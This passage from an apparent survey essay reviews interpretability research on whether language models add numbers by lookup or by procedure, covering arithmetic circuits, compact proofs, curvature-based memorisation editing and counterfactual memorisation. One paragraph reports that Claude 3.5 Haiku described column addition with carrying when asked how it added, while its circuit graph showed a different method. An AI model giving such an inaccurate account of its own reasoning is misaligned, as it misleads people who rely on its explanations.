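In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) add, subtract, multiply and divide. They used numbers small enough for each model to read as one token, up to about 1,000 in Llama3-8B. To find which parts of a model do the arithmetic, they copied intermediate results from one problem into another, as Jenner and colleagues did with chess positions. In Llama3-8B, the parts they found accounted for 96% of its performance. In the layers where the answer forms, about 200 neurons per layer, or roughly 1.5%, were enough.

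Nikankin and colleagues then plotted when each of these neurons was active for every pair of numbers. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the answers in that range. Others respond when a number is even or falls within a certain interval. Each neuron acts as a heuristic that narrows down the answer without determining it. Using an automatic matching procedure, they assigned 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of heuristic.

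Narrow rules can together single out an exact answer. For 226 − 68, if one rule favours results between 150 and 180, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, only 158 satisfies all three. Each real neuron only slightly raises the scores of the results it favours, so the right answer scores highest when enough neurons favour it.

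To test whether the model depends on these rules, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. On problems that fit the rule, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on problems that didn't. Accuracy didn't fall further partly because other rules still favoured the right answer. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer that matched a given problem brought accuracy close to zero.

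The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right, although the researchers had expected it to fail where it had too few rules. On the problems it got wrong, the neurons together gave the right answer slightly less support. By contrast, a person who knows column addition and gets a wrong answer has usually made a mistake at a particular step.

Pythia's developers published copies of the model from different stages of training, so Nikankin and colleagues could also look for a change like grokking, but they found none. The rules already accounted for most of the model's correct arithmetic after 23,000 training steps, the earliest stage at which it did arithmetic well, and they accumulated gradually until training ended at 143,000 steps. If the model had ever relied on a table of whole sums, it had stopped by step 23,000.

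"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concludes that language models add using "neither robust algorithms nor memorization". But it also calls the rules that models use memorised, and it describes each neuron as a small memory in which a pattern in the input (the key) brings up a set of favoured answers (the value). A defender of retrieval could cite that description, but the keys are properties such as "the result is between 150 and 180", which thousands of problems share and no training example states explicitly.

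### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" reports that nine quantities describe a number inside the models well enough for addition. One is the number's size. The other eight give its position on four circles, with two coordinates on each. Counting up by 2 makes a full turn of the first circle, and the other three take 5, 10 and 100. The paper calls this arrangement a generalised helix, because a point that goes round a circle while moving steadily forward traces a helix.

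Adding angles on the circles works for ordinary sums as it does for modular ones. Take 47 + 48. On the circle of 10, each step is 36°, so 47 is at 252° and 48 is at 288°. These add up to 540°, which is a full turn plus 180°, the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle of 100, each step is 3.6°, and the angles add up to 342°, the position of 95. In principle, the circle of 100 would be enough for this sum, but a small error in the angle would turn 95 into 94 or 96. The circle of 10 determines the last digit with ten times as much room for error.

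To check that the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on one sum, such as 12 + 48, and replaced its internal state for 12 with the nine-quantity helix description of 47. They then measured how much the model's score for the answer 95 rose. Over many such replacements in GPT-J, the score for the new answer rose by 7.2 on average, compared with 8.3 when they copied in the model's real state for the new number. Nine quantities chosen by a standard statistical method, without assuming a helix, gave 6.1. A control helix, fitted to the numbers in shuffled order, had no effect on the model's answers.

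Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices together at the position where the answer will appear. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 produce the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. The researchers say this is the Clock method from the small networks. They have good evidence for the inputs and output of the step that combines the two helices, but they could not isolate the step itself. They suspect it uses the trigonometric identities.

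The helix also explains less outside addition and subtraction. It did worse than the nine quantities from the statistical method on whole-number division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the models probably also represent numbers in ways the helix leaves out.

### One algorithm or a bag of rules?

Some of this disagreement is about the level of description. A neuron that responds when the result is even is a heuristic by Nikankin and colleagues' definition, but it also reads a position on the circle with period 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled GPT-J's most important neurons as mixtures of waves with the periods of their four circles. Replacing the real neurons' inputs with these mixtures preserved about 75% of the performance. Many of the "rules" may therefore be different descriptions of the same helix.

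Evidence could still decide whether the model uses one algorithm or a bag of independent rules. One algorithm should produce an intermediate result, the position of the sum, that the later neurons all use, whereas independent rules need not. Kantamneni and Tegmark found such a result at the token where GPT-J produces its answer. In some layers, the nine-quantity helix for the sum described the model's state there better than 27 statistically chosen quantities. But the effect was weaker in Llama3.1-8B, which is by far the best of the three models at adding. They suggest that the Clock may be only one of several methods working together, which would make the two accounts quite similar.

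An earlier study, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, reported that a model's neuron layers mainly estimate how large the answer is, while its attention layers mainly work out properties such as whether it is even. Nikankin and colleagues object that the models in that study had extra training on arithmetic, and that periodic features are only part of the mechanism.

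All of these experiments used numbers that fit into one token. A model that reads 47 as a single symbol can't work on the 4 and the 7 separately until it has extracted them. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models which read one digit at a time may add differently. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied longer sums in *The Shape of Addition*. They gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 problems, each adding three ten-digit numbers, and examined its internal state as it wrote each digit of the answer.

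The model writes the answer from left to right, but carries come from the right, so each digit needs a carry from columns the model hasn't written yet. In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds add up to 5, the tens to 14 and the units to 11. Before it writes the first digit, the model has to work out how much the tens and units will add to the hundreds. Wen and colleagues call this amount the carry potential. Here it is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1, so the first digit is 5 + 1 = 6.

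They propose that the model holds a slightly inaccurate estimate of the carry potential and rounds it down to a whole number. If the true value is 1.51, the estimate can be quite far off without changing the result, but if it is 0.99, a slight overestimate will produce a carry that shouldn't be there. Mistakes should then mostly be off by one and occur when the carry potential is near a whole number, which is what they observed. Simple decoders could often read the correct digit from the model's internal state even when the model had written the wrong one. Wen and colleagues used such decoders to check whether the column sum and the carry potential were consistent, and this corrected many of the errors.

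Qwen can't be using a full table of sums, because there are about $10^{30}$ possible problems. It isn't quite doing column addition either, because its carry seems to be approximate, whereas a person carries exactly 0, 1 or 2. The decoders show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it, so the main evidence for this account is how well it predicts the errors. If it is right, the model has a procedure that works on sums that weren't in its training data but is less reliable when the carry is near the boundary between two values.

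### A small table with many uses

The most detailed account of addition in a commercial model comes from researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude. *Circuit Tracing* describes their method. They train a more readable substitute for parts of the model, then graph how the substitute's features affect one another on a particular prompt. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that the researchers can label by the inputs that activate it.

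For 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku splits into two paths. One estimates the size of the answer. A feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60" leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other path works out the last digit. A feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. No step in the graph corresponds to carrying a 1, because the rough estimate already includes it.

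This division makes sense because comparing similar sums can give the approximate size of an answer but not its last digit. For the last digit, the model in effect uses the table of single-digit sums that children memorise. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This matches how people explain addition in its training text, but the graph shows a different method.

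The researchers looked for other texts that activate the "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature. Some didn't contain a plus sign or mention addition. One was a table of astronomical observations. Earlier measurements had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and a later one began at minute 6, so the model predicted that it would end at minute 45. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

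The 1998 result is good evidence that the model calculates the year in the citation. If it had stored the citation as a whole, there would be no reason for the wrong year to end in exactly the digit that the substituted entry gives. In another example, (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 contribute to the answer 27, so the model uses 9 as an intermediate result without writing it down. The researchers chose to study these single cases, and they don't know how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

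Like Haiku, Llama 3.1 8B reuses its arithmetic. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models, describes in *a geometric calculator* how Llama works out which month comes six months after August. It reports that Llama converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14 and converts the result back to February, rather than using a circle of twelve months.

### What each side can claim

On the process reading, the small table gives a defender of retrieval a good deal of support. When Haiku works out that a sum ends in 5, it matches the two last digits to a stored entry and gets back a stored result. Its training text must contain 6 + 9 = 15 many times. The path that estimates the size of the answer also looks somewhat like a comparison with remembered magnitudes. So retrieval happens while the model answers, and the last-digit lookup produces the only exact part of the calculation.

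But a critic can point out that the model doesn't retrieve the answer itself. The table has an entry for 6 and 9, but none for 36 + 59 or for the year of a volume of *Polymer*. The entry for 6 and 9 is used in 200 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, counting both orders. Block objected that every reply his conversation machine gave existed before anyone asked for it. That objection doesn't apply to a model that puts its answer together from a digit and an estimate.

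If lookup in small pieces is still lookup, as the defender might reply, then column addition is retrieval too. To keep the distinction, the defender needs a claim about how the model combines the pieces, for instance that it can do so only in ways its training text contains. Chollet's doubt about whether models can assemble new programs is a claim of this sort. The reuse in citations and astronomical tables doesn't refute it, because Haiku's training text presumably included many of both.

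The critic shouldn't overstate the case either. Consecutive numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so Haiku's estimate has to be within five of the true sum for the last digit to pick out the right one. That is fairly easy for two-digit numbers. For ten-digit numbers, Haiku would have to estimate the sum to within a few parts in ten billion, so it would need another way to add.

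## Can the distance between table and procedure be measured inside a network?

The addition circuits researchers have found mix stored entries with calculation, and the mixture differs between networks. This suggests treating the difference between a table and a procedure as one of degree, but then we need a way to measure it. A trained network has a fixed size, so we can't measure how its storage grows as the task gets bigger. We have to measure something else, such as how much work it takes to prove that the network's answers are correct.

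### Proofs shorter than the table

To guarantee that a table of answers is correct, someone has to read every entry, because each could be wrong whatever the others contain. A checker who reads an eighth of the table and finds no mistakes can guarantee only 12.5% accuracy. Column addition takes much less work to check. Once someone has verified its 200 entries and the loop that applies them, the guarantee covers sums of any length. So if a guarantee covers far more inputs than anyone examined, the system's answers must depend on one another in a way that a table's entries don't.

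Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Each transformer reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. On average, the networks got 99.92% of the $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible lists right.

The researchers first worked out how the networks find the largest number in a list. Each network has a single attention head, which weights each number and copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. A number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it. The hardest lists are ones like 50, 49, 49, 49, where the other three numbers are each one below the largest. Even there, 50 gets 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or about 53%, of the weight, so the output favours it.

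In this work, a proof is a program that calculates a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights, together with an argument that the bound holds whatever the weights are. The simplest program runs the network on every list. A shorter one uses the fact that an attention head produces a weighted average. If the network answers correctly when the spare places in a list are all 12s, and also when they are all 7s, it will answer correctly when they are a mixture of the two. The program then only has to check lists built from the largest number, the last number (where the network produces its answer) and one other. There are about 87,000 ways to choose these three. The shortest programs also use the finding that the attention a number receives rises steadily with its size. They treat all the numbers well below the largest as one group and assume the worst case for that group.

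| What the proof checks | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees | Numbers left to fill in |
|---|---|---|---|
| every list | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
| lists built from three numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| groups of such lists | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |

The last column shows how many numbers it would take to describe the network's behaviour completely, if the proof is right about the network's structure. For the first proof, those numbers form a full table, with a score for each of the 64 possible answers to each of the 16.8 million lists.

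The third proof is the clearest evidence against a table. It takes about 2.1 million operations. Even if reading an entry took only one operation, that would cover just an eighth of a table of 16.8 million answers and guarantee at most 12.5% of them, whereas the proof guarantees 70.2%. The second proof takes about 34 million operations, enough to read the whole table, so it has an advantage only for longer lists. Adding a fifth number would multiply the size of the table by 64 but the number of operations in this proof by only about 1.6.

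These networks were unlikely to hold such a table, since each has only about 8,300 weights. Gross and colleagues chose a task where they could compare the accuracy each proof guarantees with the true accuracy, which shows how much a shorter proof weakens the guarantee. A proof that simplifies part of the network must assume that whatever it leaves out does the most damage possible, so the guarantee drops when the simplification is inaccurate. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was higher for networks that fitted the simplified description of attention more closely. They could not simplify the copying step in this way, so the proof still has to write out a 64-by-64 table for that step and check it.

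A short proof is evidence that a network isn't a table, but if nobody has found one, we can't tell whether the network is a table or contains a method that nobody has understood yet. A short proof also doesn't distinguish a procedure from a blend of stored examples. The machine that averages four corner sums would have a very short proof, because the average of those sums equals the right answer by simple algebra.

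*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a test for any account of a network's mechanism, but the method is hard to scale. Gross and colleagues say the main obstacle is that small errors accumulate. The attention calculation multiplies several weight matrices together. Simplifying the product introduced little error, but when the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the estimated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. Their networks had only one layer and lacked the neurons that do much of the arithmetic in language models. For larger models, they suggest giving up worst-case guarantees and estimating what typically happens.

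### Weights that many texts use

A different measure, how widely a model uses each part of its weights, already works on a language model of ordinary size. Each entry in a table serves one input, while a procedure applies the same parts to many inputs. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to OLMo-2 7B, which has seven billion weights and publicly available training text.

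Imagine pushing the model's weights slightly in some direction, which usually means changing many of them at once in fixed proportions. If the model's loss rises steeply, the loss is strongly curved in that direction, and the model's predictions depend on it. If the loss barely changes, the direction is flat. The researchers estimate the average curvature along a direction $v$ from

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (g_i \cdot v)^2,$$

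where $N$ is the number of tokens in a sample of text and $g_i$ lists how sensitive the model's prediction at token $i$ is to each weight. Calculating this for billions of weights would be hopeless, so they use an approximation called K-FAC, which needs only averages of the numbers that enter and leave each layer. They collected these averages from about 20 million tokens.

Suppose the sample has a million tokens. A direction that matters moderately to every prediction might contribute 1 to the curvature at each token, for an average of 1. A direction that matters only for reciting one passage might contribute 1,000 at a single token and nothing elsewhere, for an average of 0.001. The second direction is much more sharply curved for that passage, but looks almost flat over the whole sample. Other memorised passages don't raise its average, because they rely on other directions. Merullo and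 colleagues say that these individual directions largely cancel in the average. It may be more accurate to say they are diluted, since a sum of squares can't contain negative terms.

In three of the model's 32 layers, the researchers ranked the directions in two of the weight tables by curvature. They kept the most curved directions, which together accounted for 60% of the total curvature, and removed the flatter ones. To test recitation, they gave the model the first 64 tokens of passages it had memorised and checked whether it reproduced the next 48 exactly. It did so 99.9% of the time before the edit and 3.4% of the time afterwards. The edited model also completed only 16.1% of a set of famous quotations that it had memorised. An earlier method uses labelled examples of memorised text to learn which weights to switch off. It worked about as well on passages like those examples, but the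 model could still complete 60% of the quotations. So flat directions seem to carry recited text whatever its subject.

They then tested the edited model on other tasks. The table gives its score as a percentage of the unedited model's.

| Kind of task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| questions with a source supplied | 93–99% |
| questions about facts from memory | 74–86% |
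| mathematics | 66–74% |
| reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Two of these rows use the same set of trivia questions. The model kept 83% of its score when it had to answer from memory and 95% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia page. The edit therefore damaged the model's store of facts more than its ability to find an answer in a text.

The difference between reasoning and arithmetic can show up within a single answer. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The unedited model calculates that Charleston has 80 and Toulouse 160, writes 20 + 80 + 160, and gives 260. The edited model writes the same steps, including both multiplications, but gets the final sum wrong, giving 220.

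Merullo and colleagues offer two possible explanations for this apparent evidence of memorisation. A model of this size may have memorised the arithmetic problems, or precise calculation may require directions that the model rarely uses for anything else. A sophisticated method like the rotating numbers that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe could therefore look as flat as a collection of narrow rules. Most text contains no sums, so even a perfect adding procedure would be unused at most tokens, and the average would dilute its effect as it does that of memorised passages.

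The same effect also appears in factual recall. The edited model's accuracy barely changed on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on who runs which company. If curvature separated memory from reasoning, both kinds should have suffered, because nobody can deduce a country's largest city. We would expect common facts to survive if curvature measures how often the model uses something.

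The range for logical reasoning also covers only some of the benchmarks. The edited model kept 63% of its score on a task that involves counting objects in a list and 88% on one about following directions. Counting is close to arithmetic, so the first result isn't surprising, but neither task fits neatly into the order of the table. The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its uncertainty about the next token from the equivalent of 19 equally likely choices to 23.

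The experiment does establish that one edit can nearly eliminate recitation while leaving many reasoning tasks intact. Training produced both abilities, so both count as retrieval under the origin reading, but they rely on different parts of the weights. Anyone who claims that the model solves logic puzzles by reciting solutions would have to explain why it still solves them after losing most of its ability to recite. The result challenges Shalizi's view less, because the formulas he describes are patterns that many texts share. We would expect a model to store them in highly curved directions, which the edit keeps.

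### One network with a rule and exceptions

Nobody knows in advance which answers a model has to memorise from real text, so Merullo and colleagues also trained image classifiers on photographs of which 10% had random labels. No rule can predict a random label, so a network that reproduces one must have stored something about that picture. The network gave the random label for 81.6% of these pictures before the researchers removed the flat directions and 3.5% afterwards, while the share it classified correctly rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. It also classified new photographs more accurately. The network already had much of what it needed to classify the mislabelled pictures correctly, but the memorised labels had overridden it.

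Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, turned this kind of situation into a mathematical model that they could solve. Each training input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers. With probability $1 - \varepsilon$, its label follows the rule

$$y = \operatorname{sign}(w_\star \cdot x),$$

where $w_\star$ is a fixed list of weights that the learner never sees. With probability $\varepsilon$, the label is a coin toss, which stands for a fact such as the name of a capital city. The learner doesn't know which labels are which. It gets one score for applying the rule to new inputs and another for remembering the coin tosses. To the learner, the coin tosses look exactly like errors in the data, and most earlier theory treated memorising them as something to tolerate at best. Here it is half the job.

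A linear model, which has one weight for each number in the input, can't both learn the rule and fit the facts well. If it found $w_\star$ exactly, it would get about half the facts wrong, and adjusting its weights to fit those facts moves it away from the rule.

A kernel machine, which compares each new input with stored training examples, has more room. In this setting, its performance depends on only two properties of the kernel, so Farné and colleagues can represent a whole class of kernels by

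$$K = \mu_1^2\,\rho + \mu_\star^2\,\rho^2,$$

where $\rho$ is the similarity of two inputs, equal to about 1 for an input and itself. Suppose each input has 10,000 numbers. Two unrelated inputs then typically have a similarity of about 0.01 in one direction or the other. The first term lets every training example have a small say about a new input, and together these small contributions point towards the rule. In the second term, 0.01 becomes 0.0001, which is too small to matter even over thousands of examples. But when the machine meets one of its own training inputs again, the second term is at full strength, and it can return the stored label.

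The machine works best on both tasks when these two terms are in the right proportion. For the squared-error loss, Farné and colleagues found that this happens when

$$\frac{\mu_\star^2}{\mu_1^2} = \frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1.$$

The right ratio is 0.94 when 10% of the labels are facts, which makes the two terms about equally strong, and 5.3 when half are. At the right ratio, the machine memorises every fact and learns the rule as well as any kernel machine with this loss can. With a larger ratio, it still memorises every fact but learns the rule less well. With a smaller one, it can either memorise every fact or learn the rule as well as possible, depending on regularisation, a penalty on large weights that discourages fitting individual examples.

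Storing facts this way slows the learning of the rule. With the squared-error loss, a hundred times as many training examples eventually cut the error on new inputs to about a tenth. The best possible statistical method, which doesn't have to store the facts, would cut it to about a hundredth. Farné and colleagues don't know whether any network can learn the rule at that faster rate while still storing the facts.

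In this model, one can set the balance between memory and rule in advance as a number. The model also complicates both sides' picture of a learned rule. A kernel machine uses stored examples, so a defender can say that it retrieves even when it applies the rule. But for the first term, the machine could equally well discard the examples and store a single list of $d$ weights that approximates the direction of $w_\star$. The second term affects the output only when a particular stored example appears again as input.

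Farné and colleagues also tested networks that learn their own features, using small photographs from a standard collection. Cats had one label and dogs the other, while 1,228 pictures of cars had random labels. The researchers trained each network, froze everything except its last layer, and refitted that layer with different amounts of regularisation. In a four-layer network, the version that did best on new cats and dogs still gave the correct label for every car it was trained on. In a two-layer network, the version that did best on the animals got some of the car labels wrong. The researchers can't attribute the difference to depth alone, and their theory doesn't explain how training finds such features. But the same network can recall arbitrary labels for some pictures and apply a general distinction to others, so the question of whether it retrieves may have no single answer.

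### Counting what the rule doesn't explain

If we know the rule that generated the data, we can measure memorisation in bits. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained small transformers on an artificial language of 60 words in six categories of ten. Every sentence has six words, one from each category, in one of two permitted orders, so there are $2 \times 10^6$ possible sentences. A model that has learned the grammar perfectly but has memorised no particular sentences should give each of them the same probability. Its surprisal would then be $\log_2(2 \times 10^6)$, or 20.9 bits per sentence, compared with 35.4 bits for a model that has learned only the vocabulary.

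If a model needs fewer than 20.9 bits per training sentence, grammar can't account for the difference. A model that had memorised a list of 100,000 sentences and gave every other sentence zero probability would need only 16.6 bits for each sentence on the list.

Wang and colleagues found that early in training, their models' surprisal fell towards 20.9 bits for both training and unseen sentences. The smallest model stayed there. The larger ones later needed fewer bits for the training sentences and more for the unseen ones, so they were memorising the training sentences and modelling the grammar less well. The modular addition network developed in the reverse order, memorising first and finding a general method later. A network can evidently lose a procedure it learned earlier in training. The measure depends on knowing the exact grammar, though, and nobody can write down the corresponding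 baseline for English.

### When several algorithms fit one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) show in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that the usual tools for identifying which algorithm a network runs can return many incompatible answers. This casts doubt on the assumption that there is a single answer that good enough tools would find. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One can calculate XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", among other ways. The network was small enough for them to search exhaustively for parts that compute XOR and for ways to interpret those parts.

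They first looked for parts of the network that give the right answers on their own and found 85. For each part, they then listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates that fit its activity, and found about 536 on average, or more than 45,000 in total. They also worked in reverse, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that behave like an algorithm's intermediate steps when altered. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

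The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the first method rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions, presumably because the network then had less spare capacity for accidental matches.

Defenders of retrieval could argue from this result that if the methods that found one procedure would also have found several others, there is little reason to believe the network runs any of them. But XOR has only four possible inputs, so its complete table has four rows, and at that size a table and a procedure hardly differ. Which of two formulas a network uses for XOR is also a finer question than whether it consults a table. The Clock and the Pizza, for example, are different algorithms, but neither stores a table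 of sums. The result doesn't affect compact proofs, because a compact proof guarantees something about the weights even if other explanations also fit.

Méloux and colleagues consider several replies. One is that researchers may not need an explanation to be unique if it lets them predict and control what a network does, just as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but predict the same motions. Another is to demand more of an explanation, for example that it also account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't settle the matter in their experiments. They accept that large language models may differ from their toy networks but say someone would have to show why the problem disappears. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, they still found 3,209 working circuits in the last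 few layers alone.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise a more general objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. To test whether a network runs an algorithm, researchers need a map from the network's internal states to the algorithm's steps. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under reasonable assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated.

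A lookup table shows how this can happen. Suppose a machine stores the sum of every pair of two-digit numbers, and its internal state records only which pair it received. A researcher wants to show that it does column addition. For 47 + 48, the map takes the machine's state, computes that the units produce a carry, and outputs "carry 1". The researcher then sets the carry to 0. Column addition would now give 85, so the map changes the machine's state to the one for 37 + 48, and the machine looks up 85. The table passes a test meant to show whether a system uses its carries, even though only the map did any column addition.

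Most researchers avoid this by using linear maps, which can only multiply a network's internal numbers by constants and add them up. Such a map usually can't compute a carry that the network hasn't already computed. But using linear maps means assuming that networks store information linearly, which the definition of a match doesn't require. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because once more complicated maps are allowed, there is no principled limit on how complicated they can be.

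The objection has more force against some experiments than others. Jenner and colleagues set a single number in Leela's network to zero, and the right move became much less likely. That result didn't depend on an elaborate map. Controls also help to answer the objection. The kind of decoder that read the third move from the trained network usually failed on a copy with random weights. If the decoder had been working out the move by itself, it should have done about as well on both. These precautions show whether a particular result came from the map, but they don't provide a general rule for how complicated a map may be.

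Another way to choose between algorithms is to find inputs for which they give different outputs. The ordinary test loss may not help, because test data usually resemble training data, and two models can have the same loss there while following different rules. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) study artificial languages defined by several rules, and give models prompts that already break one of them. For example, a language might require all the a's to come before the b's, and equal numbers of each. The prompt "baa" breaks the first rule, so no sentence in the language begins that way, and the loss on ordinary test sentences doesn't measure how a model would continue it. A model that has learned the second rule separately can still add one b to make the numbers equal, then stop. Mészáros and colleagues compared transformers with several other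 kinds of network on such prompts to see how a network's design affects which rules it continues to follow.

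## What happens when the nearby examples are missing?

Test inputs on which two algorithms give different answers are most useful when the researcher also controls the training data. A lookup table can't answer a sum that was left out of training, and a method that relies on similar examples should struggle when all of them are missing. A general procedure for computing sums should still work if the remaining examples were enough to learn it. Researchers have tested this by removing chosen examples, retraining the network and checking which answers changed.

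### Measuring dependence on one example

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, turn this comparison into a definition of memorisation. For a training method $A$, a training set $S$ and an example consisting of an input $x_i$ and its label $y_i$, the amount of memorisation is

$$\operatorname{mem}(A, S, i) = \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i) = y_i].$$

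The first term is the chance that a network $h$ gives the right label after training on everything. The second is the same chance after training on everything except that example. These are probabilities because training involves randomness, such as the starting weights. Suppose a photograph of a cat has the label "dog". If networks trained on it output "dog" 95% of the time, and networks trained without it output "dog" 5% of the time, the score is 0.9. An ordinary photograph of a cat scores close to zero, because a network can label it correctly after training on other cats. This measure is called counterfactual memorisation.

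Directly measuring the effect of leaving out each of 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs, since each example needs its own set of networks. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, giving each network a random 70% of the pictures. Each picture was left out of training for about 600 networks and included for the other 1,400, so Feldman and Zhang could reuse the same networks for every picture.

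About 32% of the pictures scored 0.3 or more. Removing them all lowered accuracy on new pictures by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for an equally large random set, so memorising them had helped. Feldman and Zhang also measured how much each training picture affected the answers on new pictures. For 1,462 test pictures (2.92% of the test set), a single memorised picture raised the chance of a right answer by at least 15 percentage points. In most of these cases, the two pictures look alike. For this small share of answers, the network behaves much as if it were comparing the new picture with one stored example.

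The score can be misleading, though. If a passage occurs a thousand times in the training text, removing one copy has almost no effect, so the passage scores near zero even if the model can recite it. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) treats this as an advantage because it filters out common knowledge. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the texts that scored highly across 400 trained models were mostly unusual ones, such as tables, bulleted lists and passages in capitals.

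A high score doesn't establish retrieval either. The one-weight network that learned to double numbers from the single example (3, 6) would have learned nothing without that example, but it answers by multiplying. Learning more about the process requires removing a group of similar examples and seeing which answers go wrong together.

### A gap in the addition table

Hu and colleagues tested this with addition. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When they trained it on a random 70% of the sums, it got all the others right. They then trained it on every sum except those in which both numbers were from 40 to 60, which left out 441 of about 10,000 pairs. This gave the model more training sums than before, and each number from 40 to 60 still appeared in sums with numbers outside that range.

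The model answered correctly near the edges of the square but failed towards the middle, leaving what Hu and colleagues call a hole. They found holes wherever they put the square, and when the numbers ran up to 499. Holes also appeared with addition modulo 113, addition in base nine, the formula $a + 2b + 3$ and word problems about the legs and heads of rabbits and chickens. Making all the numbers equally common in training did not remove the hole.

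When the square of held-out sums had a side of 10 instead of 20, GPT-2 got every sum right. With the larger square, the nearest training sum to 50 + 50 is 39 + 50, eleven steps away. With the smaller one, it is 44 + 50, six steps away. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model relies on similar cases. They say this describes its behaviour and doesn't mean that it fetches cases from a database.

They also tested GPT-3.5 with examples in the prompt. The model could rarely add in base nine without help, so they gave it ten worked sums. Five differed from the test sum in only one digit and five were random. The researchers then removed different combinations of these examples. They had chosen 14 test sums where the examples helped a great deal, and in all 14 the similar examples contributed more than the random ones. This result bears more directly on the process reading, because the model can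 use the examples in its prompt while it answers, and removing them doesn't change its weights.

### Does a hole show retrieval?

The hole in GPT-2's addition shows that the model hadn't learned column addition the way a person does. But accurately blending neighbouring sums wouldn't leave a hole either. The average of 39 + 50 = 89 and 61 + 50 = 111 is 100, the right answer for 50 + 50. The machine that blends four corner sums would get every sum in the square right, so testing for holes wouldn't reveal that it was blending.

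A hole could also come from a rule that differs from addition only where there was no training data. Suppose a network adds by combining a rough estimate of the answer with an exact last digit, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to. If it trained only on sums outside the square, its estimates might be off by more than five in the middle of the square. It would then give wrong answers there without looking up any stored sums.

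The wrong answers can help distinguish these explanations. In one experiment, Hu and colleagues trained a network with the design of Llama-2-7B from scratch on base-nine addition, where the digits run from 0 to 8. The missing square covered numbers from 280 to 420 in base ten. The model correctly gave 788 for 400 + 388, but it gave 500 instead of 800 for 400 + 400. For 400 + 401, 400 + 402 and 400 + 403, it gave 501, 502 and 503. It usually failed when both numbers began with 4.

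Hu and colleagues take these errors as evidence that the model leans on closely related cases, but the errors look more like a gap in a rule. The nearest training sum is 400 + 340 = 740, and neither copying nor averaging answers of that size could produce 500. The model also got the last two digits right every time. In base nine, the numbers that begin with 4 run from 324 to 404 in ordinary notation, so every sum of two such numbers was in the missing square. The model had therefore never seen 4 + 4 in the leading column, where it made its errors.

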